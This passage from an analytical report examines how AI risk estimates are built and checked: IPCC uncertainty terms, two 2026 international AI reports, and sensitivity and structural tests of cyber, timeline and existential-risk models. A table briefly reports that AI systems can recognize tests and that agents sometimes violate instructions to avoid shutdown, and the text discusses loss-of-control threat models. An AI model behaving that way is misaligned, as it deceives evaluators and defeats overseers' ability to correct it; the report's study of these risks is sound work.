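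The InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures later that year. It wanted review editors to make sure that authors dealt with reviewers' comments. It also found that some authors had claimed high confidence in statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to refute. The council recommended that all three groups rate evidence and agreement, as the group on limiting climate change already did. The IPCC drew up a protocol for correcting errors in past reports, and guidance on which literature authors may use and on the role of review editors.

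The glacier case is a discouraging example of review, because Japan asked the right question and it made no difference. Publishing the comments was more useful, since anyone could look up the question and the inadequate reply and see where the process had broken down.

### The method in use

IPCC authors have taken up the vocabulary. Mach and colleagues (2017) found that authors used the defined terms more often, and used more of them, in the fifth assessment than in the fourth. Janzwood (2020) found a further increase in the special reports that followed. *Uncertainty* summarizes both studies and notes that Mach's team had held IPCC roles. These counts are good evidence that authors use the terms, but they don't measure how well. Some of the growth may be defensive, since authors know that delegates will challenge any sentence without a defined term.

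Readers often misunderstand the terms. In 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that people in 24 countries who read sentences from IPCC reports took the probabilities to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to the term helped. Mastrandrea and colleagues also mention that readers may interpret the same term differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. This would matter a lot for AI, where the outcome may be a catastrophe.

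A more basic complaint is that confidence levels rest on expert judgment that nobody can fully trace. A different group of experts might have read the same studies and chosen "medium" instead of "high". *Uncertainty* calls this "judgment uncertainty" and says the IPCC generally does not assess it. It is also getting harder to check how authors select studies. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, reports that the share of climate studies the IPCC cites has fallen from 60% in its first assessment to about 15% in its sixth. Authors may be choosing better studies, but they may also be missing important ones. The main reports now run to 2,000 or 3,000 pages, so following an account takes a lot of work.

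Some risks fit the scales badly. The fourth assessment left rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets out of its sea-level projections. It noted the omission, but a levee built to match the published range would not have protected against the additional rise those changes could cause. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore encourage authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences. *Uncertainty* also argues that a "key finding" now has to carry a calibrated term, which pushes aside knowledge that authors can't easily rate, such as anthropologists' studies of single communities.

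Governments have also learned to use the vocabulary to challenge findings. At the 2021 approval meeting, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally". The delegates agreed to say that humans had unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, and dropped the broader phrase "climate system". Saudi Arabia also objected to "dominant" in another sentence, arguing that it was not one of the IPCC's calibrated terms. *Uncertainty* interprets these objections as attempts to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings that are hard to quantify. The scales were meant to make authors more honest about what they don't know, but a hostile delegate can use them to demand more doubt about findings that are almost certain.

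### Two international reports on AI

Two groups now write international assessments of AI for governments, and neither describes a system like the IPCC's for recording the evidence behind each judgment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit and came out in February. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first report and co-chairs the panel of 40 experts that wrote the second.

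| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN preliminary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined terms for confidence or likelihood | Yes | None in its account of its methods | None |
| Record of how authors judged the evidence | Traceable accounts | Citations and lists of evidence gaps | Citations for many claims and a list of evidence gaps |
| Outside review before publication | Experts and governments, in rounds | Subject experts, then government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | None described |
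| Published comments and replies | Yes | None described; the reviewers are named | None |

Bengio and colleagues had a serious review process, with reviewers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and dozens of civil society groups, and they incorporated feedback "where appropriate". But outsiders can't see what a company asked for or whether the writers agreed. They also can't tell how strong some of the claims are. For example, the report says AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks, but without a probability scale, one reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 95%.

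The United Nations panel did less, which is not surprising given that it had only three months between its first meeting and publication. Its members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings but do not have to endorse every point. Readers therefore know that the experts disagreed, but not about what. The panel plans to consult outside experts from now on. In the United Nations (2026) press release, the UN's technology envoy nevertheless described the realities in the report as "independently verified", which seems too strong for a document with no described outside review.

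The two reports also differ on the risk of losing control of AI. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems lack the capabilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. In July, the UN panel wrote that as people give AI systems more agency, "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly", and that current oversight can't adequately manage it. New evidence may have appeared in those five months. The two groups may also have meant different things by loss of control. Bengio and colleagues were describing systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, while losing control of one agent could be a much smaller event. With traceable accounts, a reader could tell which explanation was right.

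### An AI claim as a traceable account

The UN panel's sentence about losing control has no citation, although the panel cites relevant studies elsewhere. The table below shows how the claim might look in the IPCC's format. The evidence comes from the two reports, but the ratings are invented, and neither group has endorsed them.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
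| AI systems can sometimes recognize a test, so testers may miss dangerous behavior | Medium: experiments on several systems | High: both reports describe it | High |
| AI agents sometimes violate their instructions, including to avoid being shut down | Medium: laboratory results, and a growing number of cases of violated instructions | Medium: the results leave open how often this happens in ordinary use | Medium |
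| More autonomy makes it more likely that operators lose control of an agent | Limited: an inference from the two rows above, with no measured rate | Medium: the reports differ on how close the danger is | Low |

The finding itself could then read as follows:

> **Illustration.** Giving AI agents more autonomy raises the chance that an operator loses control of one, meaning that the agent acts against instructions and the operator cannot stop it (limited evidence, medium agreement, low confidence). The size of the increase is unknown.

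The rewritten sentence requires a definition of "losing control", because nobody can rate the evidence for an undefined event. It also drops "significantly", because the evidence doesn't show how large the increase is. The original sentence seems to support a high probability at some step of a risk model, but the rewritten one supports only the direction of the effect, so the modeler still has to justify the number.

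Policymakers may well read "low confidence" as "unlikely" and stop worrying. Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve low-confidence findings for areas of major concern and ask authors to explain carefully why they include them. Loss of control is clearly such an area, so the explanation should appear next to the rating.

### A standing body for AI risk models

Several people have proposed something like the IPCC for AI. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes gathering evidence from getting scientists to agree on what it means. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best available summary of the evidence, but he knows of no established process for reaching consensus on AI policy. He wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to run such a process.

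Bommasani would borrow several practices from the IPCC. IPCC authors reach agreement through discussion rather than by voting, and when they can't agree, they use the calibrated terms to show their disagreement. He rejects the international AI summits as a venue because they are too political. NeurIPS also has a drawback as a venue, because it depends heavily on funding from AI companies with an interest in the answers. He thinks it can manage this much as it already handles conflicts of interest in paper review. That may be optimistic, because a consensus on AI policy could affect a company's business far more than a decision about one paper.

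He wrote before the UN panel existed, and the panel is now the obvious candidate. SpaceDaily reported in February 2026 that it aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for global warming, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. By then it could define its likelihood terms and publish its reviewers' comments without slowing down much. However, its mandate excludes military uses of AI, so any risk model it maintained would have to leave those out.

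Maintaining risk models differs from summarizing research, and a yearly report may be too slow for it. Jackson and colleagues call for institutions that can keep models up to date. They expect the field to need several models of the same risk, which analysts could compare or average, as climate scientists do. Weather forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best. Analysts can't do this for AI catastrophes because there are no past cases to score the models against, so they would have to choose the weights by judgment and give a traceable account of that choice.

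## Sensitivity analysis: which inputs drive the answer

Sensitivity analysis measures how far a model's output moves when its inputs are changed. A traceable account explains why an author chose a number, but it doesn't show how much that number affects the result. Without sensitivity analysis, reviewers may question an input that barely affects the result and overlook one that changes it tenfold.

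### One input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input and leaves the others at their central values. In an invented example, a cyberattack needs three steps: entering a network, spreading through it, and evading the defenders. The success rate for entry is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, for spread 20% or 60%, and for evasion 10% or 90%, and the three rates are independent. Their averages are 50%, 40% and 50%, which multiply to a central estimate of 10% for the whole attack.

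Varying entry across its range moves the result from 8% to 12%. Varying spread moves it from 5% to 15%, and varying evasion moves it from 2% to 18%. An analyst with time to research only one input should probably choose evasion. This ranking depends on the ranges, because the model multiplies its inputs, so raising any one of them by a tenth raises the result by a tenth. A test that changed every input by the same percentage would rank them all equal.

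This method misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. None of the tests above gives a result over 18%, but the attack succeeds 32% of the time if all three inputs are high and 0.8% if all three are low. Evasion changes the result by 6 percentage points when entry and spread are both low, 16 when both are average, and 29 when both are high. An analyst who tests evasion only with the other two at their averages misses this variation.

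The error can be much worse when an attacker needs only one of two routes to work. If the first route succeeds 95% of the time, raising the second from 0% to 90% increases the overall chance of success from 95% to only 99.5%, so the second route looks irrelevant. If defenders then cut the first route's success rate to 5%, the same change in the second increases the overall chance from 5% to 90.5%.

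### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based measures let all the inputs move at once. They start from the variance of the output Y, which is its average squared distance from its mean, and ask how much of it each input Xᵢ accounts for. The first-order index is:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result for someone who knows only Xᵢ. In the example, that average is 2% if evasion is 10% and 18% if evasion is 90%. Both are 8 points from the overall mean, which gives a variance of 64 squared points. The variance of the full model is about 113, so the index is 64/113, or 57%. Learning the true value for evasion would, on average, remove 57% of the variance.

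The total index also counts the interactions:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs but Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total-order index of Xᵢ is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known. If it is close to zero, the analyst can safely fix Xᵢ. A low first-order index doesn't justify fixing it, because Xᵢ may still matter in combination with other inputs.

| Input | Possible values | First-order index | Total index | Share on the log scale |
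|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 40% or 60% | 3.5% | 7.2% | 2.7% |
| Spread | 20% or 60% | 22.1% | 37.7% | 19.5% |
| Evasion | 10% or 90% | 56.5% | 73.5% | 77.9% |

The first-order indices add up to about 82%, and interactions account for the other 18%. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts toward every input involved in it.

The last column gives each input's share of the variance in the logarithm of the result. When independent inputs are multiplied together, the log of the result is the sum of their logs, so its variance is the sum of their log variances, with no interaction terms. Each input's share is its own log variance divided by that total. The log variances here are 0.04 for entry, 0.30 for spread and 1.21 for evasion, so evasion's share is 1.21/1.55, or 78%.

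Evasion accounts for 57% or 78% of the uncertainty, depending on the scale, so the choice of scale is itself a judgment. On a log scale, a change from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. A log scale suits readers who want the right order of magnitude, but not those who want to know how much harm to expect.

These indices become misleading when inputs are correlated. In the extreme case, a model has two inputs that always rise and fall together. Knowing either one determines the output, so both have a first-order index of 100%. Both also have a total index of zero, because once one is known, the other adds no information. An analyst could conclude that each input is decisive or that neither matters, depending on which index they used.

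Shapley effects avoid this. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one at a time, records how much of the output's variance each one removes, and averages those amounts over every possible order. The shares are never negative and always add up to 100%. In the extreme case, each input removes all the variance if it comes first and none if it comes second, so each gets 50%.

But somebody has to estimate the correlations. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs and a model with ten has 45. They add that modeling the dependencies can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modeling them. An alternative is to model what causes the correlation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities.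 An analyst can then change a variable at the start of the network, such as an AI system's coding ability, and see how the change affects everything that depends on it.

### Choosing a summary

When a model produces a range of results, its author has to choose which number to put in the headline. If a model multiplies two independent factors, each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the product is 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 81% a quarter of the time. The mean is 25% and the median is 9%. Both are correct, but a reader who sees only one can't tell that the author had a choice.

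The geometric mean, the average taken on a log scale, is also 9% here. It gives much more weight to low values than the ordinary mean does. In a product of probabilities, one very low factor brings the result close to zero, and the other factors can't offset it because none of them can exceed 100%. The more uncertain steps a model has, the further the median and the geometric mean tend to fall below the ordinary mean.

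### Testing "Dissolving" AI Risk

In 2022, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applied this observation to the risk of AI catastrophe. A health economist wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaking organization that put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is built. The essay takes its structure from Carlsmith's six steps but drops the 2070 deadline, assumes that someone builds AGI, and separates AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately misuse. Its probabilities come from a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

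| Question, given the earlier steps | Average, all 42 | Average, 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
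| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the averages** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

The essay then runs 5,000 simulations. Each one picks a respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplies the six answers. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it to argue that the apparent absence of aliens is no paradox. The geometric mean of the results is 1.6%. About half the simulations give a risk below 3%, and about 5% give a risk of 50% or higher. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and it describes the simulation as reducing a naive estimate of 18.7% to 1.6%.

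That description is misleading. When the draws are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the simulations must still average about 18.7%, apart from sampling error. The figure fell because the essay switched from the mean to the geometric mean, not because adding uncertainty lowered the expected risk.

One reply is that expected harm depends on the mean. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is the product of the two factors above. The catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a precaution costing 15 would prevent it. Someone who goes by the median of 9% would decline the precaution and have an expected loss of 25, while someone who goes by the mean of 25% would take it and lose 15. This reply seems decisive to me when people have to decide before they learn more.

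The essay's recommendation to find out whether the true risk is high or low is better supported. In the same example, someone who could learn the true risk first would take the precaution only in the 81% case. Their average loss would fall from 15 to 8.5, so the information is worth 6.5 units. The mean alone isn't enough to calculate this value, because if the risk were known to be exactly 25%, there would be nothing to learn.

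The essay's own two checks don't support its claim that most plausible worlds are low-risk. One uses only the 14 experts, and the other uses the estimates of Carlsmith and his reviewers, adjusted to roughly match the Future Fund's 15%. In both, only about 35% to 40% of simulations come out below 3%, so a low-risk world is no longer the more likely one. The author concludes that the checks support the main argument, but they support only the weaker point that the results are lopsided.

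The essay acknowledges that correlation is another problem. Its simulations combine one person's answer about alignment with another person's answer about disempowerment, which removes any tendency for the same person to be pessimistic on every question. If the two factors in the 10%-or-90% example always moved together, the product would be either 1% or 81%. The mean would rise from 25% to 41%, and the chance of a risk below 10% would fall from three quarters to a half. The geometric mean would stay at 9%, because the average logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' average logarithms, whether or not the factors are correlated. So correlation is a much bigger problem for the claim about low-risk worlds than for the 1.6% figure.

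The 1.6% figure has a different weakness, its dependence on very low answers. The author changed every answer of 0% to 1% to convert the probabilities to odds. Changing them to 0.1% instead would have lowered the geometric mean by about 5% per answer and barely changed the ordinary mean.

The survey answers also show that the disempowerment step drives most of the disagreement. On a log scale, it accounts for about 62% of the gap between the two products, and the question about deliberately catastrophic tasks accounts for another 23%. The essay's claim that the experts' higher total comes "almost entirely" from disempowerment is therefore too strong.

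### Epoch's Direct Approach

Forecasts of dates can be at least as sensitive. In 2023 the research institute Epoch published the Direct Approach, a model of when AI will become transformative, meaning it changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explained the model in May 2024 and tested several of its inputs.

Epoch assumes that an AI system is as good as a human scientist if a judge can't distinguish its scientific writing from a scientist's. A scaling law predicts how much text an ideal judge would need to tell them apart, given the computation used to train the system. Human judges need more text than an ideal one, so the model multiplies this amount by a slowdown factor. AI counts as transformative once the judge needs more text than a threshold, which Epoch sets at about the length of a scientific paper.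 Epoch then uses projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when the required computation will be available.

Nobody has measured the slowdown factor, and the threshold is a matter of choice. Convergence Analysis changed each in turn:

| Version of the model | Setting | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Epoch's own: slowdown factor of 6.6 to 433 | 2033 |
| Interactive | Slowdown factor of 5 to 100 | 2039 |
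| Interactive | Threshold ten times longer | 2057 |
| Interactive | Slowdown factor of 2 to 5 | 2076 |
| Python notebook | DeepMind's original scaling law | 2054 |
| Python notebook | Epoch's refitted scaling law | 2044 |

The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Convergence Analysis found none of these settings wildly implausible, yet they move the median by up to 43 years. Each test changes only one input. The two inputs affect the date through their ratio, since a longer threshold and a faster judge both require the AI to imitate scientists more closely. Changing both in that direction would delay the date further than either test shows.

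Changes in the other direction had little effect, and the earliest median Convergence Analysis could produce was 2025. By default, the model assumes that no training run so far has produced transformative AI, which removes the low end of the range for required computation. A reader who saw only the results could mistake the effect of this assumption for evidence against early dates.

The scaling law is also an input, although it looks more like a fact. Researchers at DeepMind derived it in 2022 from more than 400 language models, and people often call it the Chinchilla law after the system they built to test it. It has this form:

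L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. E is the error that no amount of training can remove. The other four letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

In April 2024, Epoch's researchers tried to reproduce the fit. They couldn't get the original data, so they read the points off a graph in DeepMind's paper. They found that the published law did not fit those points and implied that a system of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had used about 20. The stated precision was also implausible, because it would have required about 600,000 data points and DeepMind probably had about 400.

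The refit raised β from 0.28 to 0.37 and left α almost unchanged. Small changes in an exponent have large effects over long extrapolations. If developers divide computation between N and D in the best way, the removable error is proportional to computation raised to the power −αβ/(α+β). Cutting that error to a tenth takes about three million times as much computation under the original constants and about 360,000 times as much under the new ones. In Epoch's notebook, the refit lowers the median requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ operations and raises the probability of transformative AI by 2030 from 10% to 19%.

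Even the correction involved a judgment, because Epoch's researchers left out five data points as outliers. Convergence Analysis found that including them makes the forecast much earlier still. The forecast also depends on both laws holding far beyond the range in which anyone has tested them, and for scientific papers as well as internet text.

The most surprising result in the table is the difference between Epoch's two versions. With the same scaling law, the interactive model gives 2033 and the notebook gives 2054. This unexplained 21-year difference is about twice the effect of correcting the scaling law. Convergence Analysis suspects that the versions use different values for the slowdown factor and the threshold, and calculate the required computation differently. It warns against treating the notebook's dates as an update of the published forecast.

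### What the cyber models publish

Murray and colleagues publish two kinds of sensitivity result for their nine cyberattack models. One divides the uplift from AI among the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. They use Shapley values, which divide up the change in average harm, rather than Shapley effects, which divide up the variance. When the factors are multiplied together, each factor's share is the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one, divided by the same logarithm for the total. In this report's earlier invented example, where expected damage rose from $20 million to $72 million, the chance of success accounts for 37% of the uplift, attempts for 32%, damage for 17% and the number of attacking groups for 14%.

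They found that no single factor dominates across the nine models, although the number of attempts is never the largest contributor to uplift. The comparison helps defenders see where AI assists attackers most, but it doesn't show which estimate most needs better evidence, because a factor can contribute a lot of uplift and still be well understood.

For that question they use Borgonovo's delta index, which measures how much the whole distribution of results changes once the analyst knows one input. It works better than variance when a few extreme results dominate. All four factors contributed similar amounts of uncertainty, so one good study of, say, the number of attackers would probably not narrow the total much. But the similarity may come partly from the method, because each run takes all its inputs from one expert, so knowing one input also gives a clue to the other three.

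In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, giving attackers current AI appears to reduce the expected damage, which reveals a problem with the ranges. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The estimates, which language models supplied, included the possibility that AI tools would hinder attackers, and their ranges were often much narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's.

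A narrower range can lower the average even when the best guess rises. Suppose the baseline is the earlier estimate of 2 to 60 attacks, which has a best guess of 10 and a PERT average of 17. If the estimate with AI is 8 to 16 attacks with a best guess of 11, the average is about 11. The estimator believes that AI makes attacks slightly more common, but the modelled average falls by a third.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that public access to a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime damage. Every dollar figure in the model scales with an estimate that cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying that input alone across the interval moves the added harm from about $14 billion to $136 billion a year.

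Another test allows for defenders who also use AI. About 73% of the added harm comes from common attacks such as phishing, where defensive AI is, in the paper's judgment, most advanced. If defenders cancel half of the harm from these attacks, the total falls to $43.1 billion, and if they cancel all of it, $18.25 billion remains. Also using the lowest estimate of existing cybercrime reduces that remainder to about $3.7 billion. The conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year therefore holds when both changes are made together, which is better evidence than testing each one separately.

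The result for restricted access is much weaker. It depends on how much measures such as identity checks reduce misuse, and the paper has no measurements of this. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, these measures would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

The paper also varies two stages of an attack and finds that the chance of completing the whole chain ranges from about 5% to 12%. The headline figure of $67.9 billion doesn't use this chain, so the test doesn't measure how reliable that figure is. The paper uses single values and leaves Monte Carlo simulation for later, so it can't yet show how much of the variance comes from each input.

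### Narrow ranges, fixed inputs and framing

A sensitivity index measures how uncertain the analyst claims to be about an input. In the three-step attack at the start of this section, evasion accounts for 78% of the uncertainty on a log scale. If an overconfident analyst had given evasion a range of 45% to 55%, its share would drop to 3% and the share for the spread step would rise to 85%. The analyst would then research the wrong input. In their workshop report, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the ranking of inputs stays the same when different people provide the estimates. This would catch one overconfident analyst, but not a group that shares the same mistake.

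An input that the analyst never varies has a sensitivity index of zero, however important it is. To save time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask their experts about any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time. AI can raise the success rate of one such step by a factor of at most 1.18, which seems small enough to ignore, but three together could raise the result by a factor of 1.63. Better defenses could lower the result by a much larger factor. The models assume that attackers get past every safeguard on the AI system, so no index can measure how much safeguards matter. Fixed inputs and narrow tests are also a problem in the AI 2027 timelines forecast.

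The indices also take the model's structure as given. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds up the harm from ten kinds of attack as if they were separate, although passwords stolen in one can be used to start another. Varying the dollar figures, however widely, doesn't test that assumption.

In 2013, Andrea Saltelli, a statistician who helped develop the total index, and several colleagues proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. The group included Silvio Funtowicz, who co-invented the NUSAP notation. An auditor still varies the inputs, but also looks for unstated assumptions, asks whether the modelers have understated or overstated the uncertainty, and examines who framed the question and what they wanted from the answer.

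Such an audit shows that both thresholds in this section came from outside the models. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* reports how often the risk is below 3% because the Future Fund, which was offering prizes for changing its mind, had named 3% as an estimate that would greatly change its plans. The $1 billion threshold in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* comes from a California law about single incidents, but the model adds up a year of losses from mostly small crimes. One billion dollars is only 0.2% of the cybercrime losses the model starts with, so almost any uplift would cross the threshold, which is largely why the conclusion about public access is robust.

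## Testing the structure of a model

Changing the inputs of a risk model can't reveal what its structure leaves out. Setting any one of Carlsmith's six probabilities to 100% raises his overall estimate from 5% to at most 13%, because the other five premises must still hold. An analyst who tested the inputs one at a time could easily conclude that the risk must be small. Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, put the risk above 90% in 2022. He disagreed with Carlsmith about the inputs, but he also thought the argument should list what must happen to avoid catastrophe instead of what must happen to cause it.

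Jackson and colleagues observe in their workshop report that modelers choose a structure before they estimate any input, and that this choice is hard to revisit. Reviewers seldom challenge it. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written by a health economist, reports a search of the main online forums on AI risk that found many ways of estimating inputs, including expert surveys and prediction markets, but only one published structure, Carlsmith's. Forecasts of dates have a similar problem, because several curves can fit the same data.

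### Reversing the argument

In Carlsmith's chain, disaster requires six things to happen, so it is avoided if any one of them doesn't. Soares instead lists things that have to go right for humanity to survive, including technical solutions to alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), good decisions inside the team that builds the AI, and coordination across the world. Failure at any one of these can be enough to cause disaster. Someone who answers "50%" to each of six questions gets a 1.6% chance of disaster from the first kind of chain and 98.4% from the second.

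This disagreement is about what safety requires, not how the premises are worded. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), an article accompanying an interactive version of Carlsmith's model, points out that restating each of his premises in the negative leaves the answer unchanged. The answer changes only if safety requires everything on the list to go right, rather than any one thing.

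The argument for Soares's structure is that many groups are trying to build very capable AI and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, so somebody has to stop all of them. Against this, people have survived earlier threats by improvising, without meeting a fixed list of conditions. One reader also noticed that Soares's list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith makes a similar claim an explicit step and gives it 40%. Adding a step at 40% to the six-question example would cut the 98.4% to 39%, so the reversed chain also contains a hidden judgment that strongly affects its result.

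Much of the dispute remains even when both models have the same number of steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure "much too low". He gave three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Carlsmith's three-premise version uses nearly the same premises but gives 4.6%, lower by a factor of 17. More than half of that gap, on a log scale, comes from the last premise, that misaligned systems would cause an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith puts at only 20%.

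Reversing a chain is also a good way to catch a misleading summary. In the interactive model, making Carlsmith's inputs more uncertain lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75%, as in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. In the reversed chain, more uncertainty raises the median risk. The previous section's two factors, each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, show both effects. If both must happen for disaster, the median risk is 9%, below the mean of 25%. If both must go right for safety, the median risk is 91%, above the mean of 75%.

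Ignorance can't make the world both safer and more dangerous, so these shifts in the median are not evidence of how much risk people face. But the calculation about aliens that inspired *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* estimated the probability that our galaxy contains no other civilization we could contact, and that probability does depend on how widely the estimates are spread.

### The multiple stage fallacy

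Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objects to long chains of multiplied probabilities in general. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, and multiplied them. By the time Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast in 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

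Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple stage fallacy. People multiply the unconditional probabilities of the stages, when each probability should assume that the earlier stages have happened. Even those who know this tend to underestimate how much they would change their minds if they saw the earlier stages happen. They also overlook other routes to the same outcome and avoid extreme probabilities, which is the bias against long arguments that Carlsmith discusses. A motivated skeptic can keep adding stages until the final probability is as low as they like.

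His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume the earlier steps had succeeded, and that he had modeled only one route because he thought it far more likely than the others. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* he adds that he had wanted cryonics to work and that, before building the model, he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up. He still thinks the method is useful because it makes people think through the steps, which helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go too smoothly.

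Other commenters complained that the label lets a critic dismiss an estimate for having many stages without finding a mistake in it. One reported that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used multi-stage estimates all the time. Another defended part of Yudkowsky's charge. Kaufman's model had about 30 probabilities, and he gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later failures less likely. Few people could properly account for that across 30 steps.

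I think critics are right that what Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy" isn't a fallacy. Multiplying probabilities is correct if each one assumes the earlier steps happened, and a forecast that Yudkowsky picked because it failed is weak evidence against the method. But the errors he describes are real, and a reviewer can look for each of them. Estimators can write a short account of how the earlier steps came true before estimating the next one, add a term for routes to the outcome outside the chain, and merge some steps to see whether the total probability changes.

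### Letting alignment arrive first

Carlsmith's model gives the chance that every step in its chain happens by 2070, but it doesn't track when the steps happen or whether something else happens first. A second essay by the same author as *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, tests this omission. It compares the model to a hurdle race with a single runner, who destroys humanity if they clear every hurdle, whereas the result of a real race depends on who finishes first.

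The essay's simulation therefore includes three competing events. The first is the catastrophe that Carlsmith's steps lead to, caused by AI that is out of human control. The second is a complete solution to alignment, which ends that risk. The third is any other catastrophe, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government, or people deliberately using AI to cause mass death. The computer draws a date for each event, checks which comes first, and repeats this thousands of times.

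The inputs come from the author's 2022 survey of people interested in AI risk. To isolate the effect of timing, he fixed the probability of each step at the survey average and varied only the dates. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and the median for alignment was 2060. A model that used only the medians would always have alignment arrive a few years too late, but about a fifth of the responses put alignment before catastrophe.

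A smaller invented example shows why this matters. Suppose catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and alignment in 2050, 2060 or 2070. Alignment comes first in three of the nine possible pairs of dates, so it would prevent a third of the catastrophes. Comparing only the medians, 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, would suggest that alignment comes too late.

With the survey data, the estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. According to the essay, this overstates the gain in safety, because much of the drop came from other disasters happening first. Timing mattered less when AI arrived early. Moving AI's invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, since researchers had longer to solve alignment.

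The author admits several weaknesses. The model treats alignment as a single event that removes the risk completely, although progress may be gradual. It assumes that the constraint on alignment is time, when it could be money or expertise, and it leaves out how governments might respond. Some survey questions were ambiguous, and he counted people who gave no date for alignment as believing it would never happen. He claims only that his model suits a question with a deadline, not that it is better than Carlsmith's in general.

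The essay may also count successful alignment twice. Respondents who expected researchers to solve alignment in time had a reason to give a lower probability of catastrophe. If they did, the 9.8% already allowed for some successful alignment, and the race then lowered the estimate again for the same reason. The result is good evidence that the order of events can matter as much as a large change to an input, but much weaker evidence that the risk is 6.7%.

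### Dependence between steps

Every chain also includes a judgment about how its steps are related. If two steps each have a 50% chance and are independent, both happen 25% of the time. If they always occur together, both happen 50% of the time, and if one rules out the other, they never both happen. If the second has an 80% chance once the first has happened, both happen 40% of the time. Each step's input is 50% in every case, so varying that input would not reveal the assumption about how the steps are related. The effect of this assumption grows with the length of the chain. Six steps at 50% all happen 1.6% of the time if they are independent and 50% of the time if they always occur together.

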